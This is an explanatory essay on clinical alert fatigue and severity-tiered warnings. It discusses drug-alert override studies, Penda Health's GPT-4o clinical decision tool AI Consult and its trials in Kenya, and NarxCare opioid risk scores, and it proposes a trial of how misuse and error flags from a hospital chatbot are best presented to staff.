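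In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often in a group of US primary care practices, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as dangerously low blood pressure. These practices had already removed many unimportant alerts, so a careless override was more likely to matter.

An override rate alone therefore can't show whether alerts work. A rate of 90% could mean that nine in ten alerts are worthless, or that doctors ignore good ones. The Alabama figures suggest that many were worthless. About 70% of the alerts concerned a drug the patient had already received, and 90% concerned a drug other than the one in the allergy record, usually a related one.

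But the Alabama clinicians also overrode 98.5% of alerts where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, compared with 98.9% where it wasn't. Such a small difference could mean that nearly all the serious alerts were false too, or that clinicians had stopped distinguishing them from the rest. Doctors at the hospital told Masud and colleagues that they often expected an alert to be false and picked a meaningless reason to get past it.

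### Do extra warnings crowd out the useful ones?

Alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings after receiving many of little value, could have at least two causes. Clinicians may have too much information to sort through at once, in which case the remedy would be to show fewer useless warnings. They may also get used to a particular warning and stop noticing it, in which case the remedy would be to change how it looks.

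In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians had received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine or test a diabetic patient, and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

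If the first of these relationships were causal, sending more reminders could reduce the total number that clinicians act on. Suppose a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them:

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Reminders accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 60 |
| 4 | 14% | 56 |
| 5 | 9.8% | 49 |

The study was observational, so it can't establish this. Clinicians with sicker patients get more reminders and may have better reasons to put them off.

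Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians simply got used to a warning. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of the six reminders introduced during the study. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. The number of patients a clinician saw didn't seem to affect acceptance either.

The study also had two separate streams of warnings, drug alerts and reminders, so it bears on the question of merging. Clinicians who got more drug alerts accepted more reminders. They should have accepted fewer if drug alerts made them overlook reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor explains this, such as patients who take many medicines and need closer attention. Even so, the result does not support the idea that adding one kind of warning always makes clinicians heed the others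 less.

Other evidence is mixed. The 2006 review found no visible relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden, though it had few studies to compare. But an earlier study of warnings about the blood thinner warfarin, which Ancker and colleagues cite, linked inappropriate overrides to only one factor, the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. On balance, the share of warnings that are worthless probably matters more than the total number.

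Clinicians can also lose trust in alerts without feeling tired of them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant said the local system had no effective alerts, "so we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". An operator that surveyed its reviewers about fatigue could be reassured by people who had stopped relying on the warnings.

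### Marking the serious warnings

An obvious remedy is to sort alerts by severity and make only the worst ones hard to dismiss. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals whose software used the same drug interaction information. One showed its alerts in tiers, and the other showed them all the same way.

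| Severity of interaction | Accepted with tiers | Accepted without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderate | 29% | 10% |

The 100% figure reflects the software's rules more than doctors' attention, because the tiered software didn't let a doctor order the most dangerous pairs without cancelling one of the drugs. The moderate alerts are better evidence, since doctors could override those at both hospitals. But other differences between the two hospitals could have affected the results, and accepting an alert isn't always the right decision.

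A severity label alone may have much less effect than the tiered hospital's system, which also changed what the doctor had to do. When Erasmus MC added a severity level to the text of its drug alerts, van der Sijs found that doctors were better informed but overrode more of them. A label can help doctors decide which alerts to skip, so more overriding may be an improvement if the skipped alerts are minor.

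An AI moderation layer would need more than a score for "something is wrong" to sort its warnings this way.

### AI Consult's traffic light

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to produce tiered warnings. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship and often work without a specialist nearby. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the officer finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

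| Colour | Meaning | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which the officer can open or ignore |
| Red | Critical concern | A pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing |

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* how Penda tuned the thresholds. The model gives a colour, not a probability, so Penda did this mostly by rewriting the prompt and its examples of each colour. Missing vital signs had to trigger a red alert, because an officer can't sensibly choose tests without them. Missing details of the patient's history also triggered many red alerts at first. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the officers' work too much, so Penda made that threshold more lenient.

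Some problems came from timing. Acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check of notes the officer was still writing, which led to another pop-up, until engineers stopped this. Officers also waited after each field in case a warning was coming, so Penda added the green tick to show that the check had finished. When heavy traffic slowed the system during its first month of use, Penda rebuilt parts of it to bring the average response time under three seconds.

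After this work, red alerts still covered different kinds of fault. The same pop-up appeared whether vital signs were missing from the notes or a prescription was unsafe for the patient. One officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

### Fewer errors, after some coaching

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors rated a sample of the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. That is about one fewer treatment error per 14 visits. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its researchers took part.

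The benefit was much smaller in the first month, before Penda began to coach its staff:

| | Reduction in first month (95% interval) | Reduction in main period (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment errors | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

Penda had noticed that clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, although its reviewers thought the alerts were generally good. It recruited respected colleagues to explain the tool and offer coaching. It also told clinicians how often they left a visit "in red" and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest, whose alerts were logged but not shown. Coaching probably helped, but Penda was also fixing the prompts and the slow software during the first month,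 so the comparison can't isolate the effect of coaching.

Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of any field came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while in the other group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign of learning. But clinicians may also have learned to write notes that didn't trigger red alerts, and the panel can't fully rule this out because it judged the visits from the same notes.

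The colours did carry information. The panel found treatment errors in 68% of visits whose final treatment check was red, 54% of those left in yellow and 34% of those left in green. But a green tick could easily give false reassurance when about a third of those visits had a treatment error. The panel's standard was strict, and its members often disagreed about what counted as an error, so many of the errors were probably not dangerous. A hospital that showed patients a similar tick beside a chatbot's answer would still need to explain how little the tick guaranteed.

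Because of the extra care, the median visit was longer with AI Consult (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes). About eight days later, 3.8% of the patients in the AI group who answered a call from Penda weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Good advice, partly followed

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested whether AI decision support improved patients' outcomes. The trial began just after the 2025 study ended and enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a wrong prescription.

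Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose officer didn't. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% interval ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher (0.55 to 1.08), and the trial found no significant difference.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR report, describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant. The 23% is the decrease in adjusted odds, but the tool's group had slightly more failures. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, an ambitious target for any software. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take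 about 139,000 people.

The trial's review of 1,000 red alerts helps explain why good warnings may have little effect. Six Kenyan family doctors judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The reviewers thought the officer's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. They objected to 716 responses, but officers had rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases. So in at least 484 of those 716 cases, the officer had followed some or all of the advice. Partial compliance, such as ordering a suggested test but keeping an unnecessary antibiotic, may be a bigger problem here than outright dismissal. With the older drug alerts, by contrast, reviewers usually sided with the doctor.

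The 92% isn't the alerts' precision. Advice to record a missing temperature can be safe and appropriate but make no difference to the patient. Even a very accurate alert can have little effect if the error wouldn't have hurt anyone or the clinician doesn't act.

For a rough estimate, suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients have a treatment failure, and better care at the visit would prevent 10 of these. If the alerts catch 70% of the 10 and officers fully follow 20% of the alerts, the tool prevents 1.4 failures (assuming that partial compliance doesn't help). If the detector caught 80%, the tool would prevent 1.6. If officers followed 40% of the alerts instead, it would prevent 2.8. Only the 2% failure rate and the rough level of compliance come from the trial, but an operator in this position would gain more from changing how people respond than from a slightly better classifier.

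Agweyu and colleagues introduced no new incentives for officers to use the tool, whereas Penda had actively coached them in the earlier study. The trial found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of officers with AI Consult. We can't tell from the trial whether more coaching would have turned these improvements into fewer treatment failures.

Tiers can also rank an important warning too low. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate, and when she listened to his chest she heard a sign of a possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. An officer who had learned to open only red alerts would have missed the alert. Michigan Public reports that Njeri finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

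### NarxCare

Opioid risk scores are the closest clinical example of combining misuse and patient harm in one measure. Both clinicians and law enforcement have used US state databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs. NarxCare, a product of Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss Health), turns a patient's records in such a database into scores shown to doctors and pharmacists.

It gives separate scores for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, each from 000 to 999. The last digit is the number of active prescriptions of that type, so a narcotic score of 504 means the patient has four. The rest of the score rises with the number of prescribers and pharmacies, the amount of the drug and the overlap between prescriptions. Recent prescriptions count for more. Another score estimates the risk of an unintentional fatal overdose.

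NarxCare therefore doesn't add misuse and overdose risk into one total, but the same records can be evidence of either. Someone who gets opioids from five doctors may be in danger because no doctor sees the total dose, or may be deceiving all five to obtain drugs. A cancer patient with five specialists can have much the same records. The clinician can't tell from the score which explanation is right, and has to supply one.

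The validation evidence has the same ambiguity. In 2016 the company published its own analysis of how well an earlier version of the narcotic score predicted overdose deaths. In 2021 Gerald Cochran and colleagues compared the narcotic score with how pharmacy customers in Indiana and Ohio answered a World Health Organization questionnaire about problem drug use, and judged the score a useful first screen. That is reasonable evidence for starting a conversation about opioids, but problem use and fatal overdose are different outcomes. Neither study tested whether showing doctors the score improves patients' health. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned in its 2022 opioid guideline that scores from these databases had not been validated against outcomes such as overdose.

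The two readings call for different responses. A patient at risk of an overdose may need naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and a careful review of doses. A doctor who suspects drug-seeking may refuse to prescribe, which can increase the overdose risk that the score was meant to detect. In a 2021 study of more than 100,000 US patients on long-term opioids, Alicia Agnoli and colleagues found 9.3 overdoses per 100 person-years after doctors began to reduce the dose, compared with 5.5 among patients whose dose stayed the same. Patients whose doctors cut their dose may already have been at higher risk, so the reduction didn't necessarily cause the whole difference. Still, even a perfectly accurate risk score could do harm if it led doctors to cut patients off.

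Maia Szalavitz described one such case in Wired in 2021. Kathryn, a graduate student in Michigan with endometriosis, a painful disease of the tissue that lines the womb, went to hospital in severe pain in July 2020. A few days into her stay, staff told her she would get no more opioids. Her gynaecologist's practice then dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report. She eventually worked out that the database probably included drugs vets had prescribed for her pets under her name.

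One case can't show how often this happens, and nobody appears to have published a rate. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, argued in the California Law Review in 2022 that such scores are likely to disadvantage women, racial minorities and people with complex illnesses. The inputs alone explain why the last group would be at a disadvantage, since people with several illnesses tend to see several doctors.

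The company replies that NarxCare is meant to support clinical judgement, not replace it, and that nobody should base a decision on the score alone. That is sound advice, and a careful doctor who checked the underlying prescriptions might have noticed the vet's name. But the Kenyan trial and the override studies show that the effect of a warning depends heavily on how busy clinicians respond to it, and a three-digit score that looks conclusive makes it easier for them to skip the checking.

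The FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support listed software that identifies possible opioid addiction from prescription patterns and other patient data as an example of a medical device. In 2023 the Center for US Policy, a non-profit, petitioned the agency to act against NarxCare as an unapproved device. The FDA has since replaced the 2022 guidance, and does not appear to have ruled publicly on whether NarxCare needs its clearance. One question under the current guidance is whether clinicians can independently review the basis for a NarxCare score, since the full formula is proprietary.

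### What mixing does to attention and trust

Clinicians seem to respond less when many of their warnings are repeated or useless, and dividing warnings into tiers may help if the tiers change what the reader has to do. The evidence on attention doesn't show that two good detectors on one screen would harm each other. In the New York clinics, a heavier load of drug alerts was associated with better responses to reminders.

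A merged AI queue would be risky because error flags would far outnumber misuse flags, by about 76 to 1 in the million-turn example. A pharmacist working through it would learn to expect errors and might treat a rare misuse flag as just another error.

Mixed warnings can also damage patients' trust. If a hospital presents a warning as possible misuse, a patient who only received a bad answer may come under suspicion, as Kathryn did. She may then tell the staff less, leaving less information for the next dose check. This is a reason to keep the labels and responses separate, even if one model produces both scores.

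### A trial with two kinds of warning

Researchers could cheaply test the effect of a label by giving doctors identical written cases, including the prescription history and score, and randomly labelling the score "overdose risk", "possible misuse" or just "risk". They would then count how many doctors offered naloxone, checked the prescription records or refused treatment. If the "risk" label led to as many refusals as "possible misuse", that would be good evidence that doctors read an ambiguous score as a warning about misuse.

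The effect of mixed warnings on staff attention needs to be tested in real work. A good way to start would be Penda's silent logging, which it calls "shadow mode". A hospital could run a misuse detector and an error detector on its chatbot for a month without showing anyone the flags, while keeping its existing safeguards, to learn how many of each kind to expect. It would then randomly assign pharmacists and security staff to one of three displays: a single unlabelled list, a single list with labels and tiers, or separate lists. The flags would have to be the same in every group, so that only the presentation differed.

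Real misuse would be too rare to measure, so the hospital would add staged cases of misuse and honest error, each with a known correct response. To detect a rise in correct responses from 60% to 70%, it would need about 350 staged cases of each kind in each group, or more if a few people handled most of them. The trial should run for several months, because staff take time to learn whether a warning is worth reading.

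The hospital should also count how many honest patients staff treated as suspects, and ask patients afterwards whether they had withheld anything. If staff handled both kinds of staged case as well with the single unlabelled list as with separate lists, and treated no more honest patients as suspects, the clinical argument against mixing would mostly fail. If staff did as well with the labelled and tiered list as with separate lists, but worse with the unlabelled one, the hospital could safely keep one list, provided it kept the two scores.
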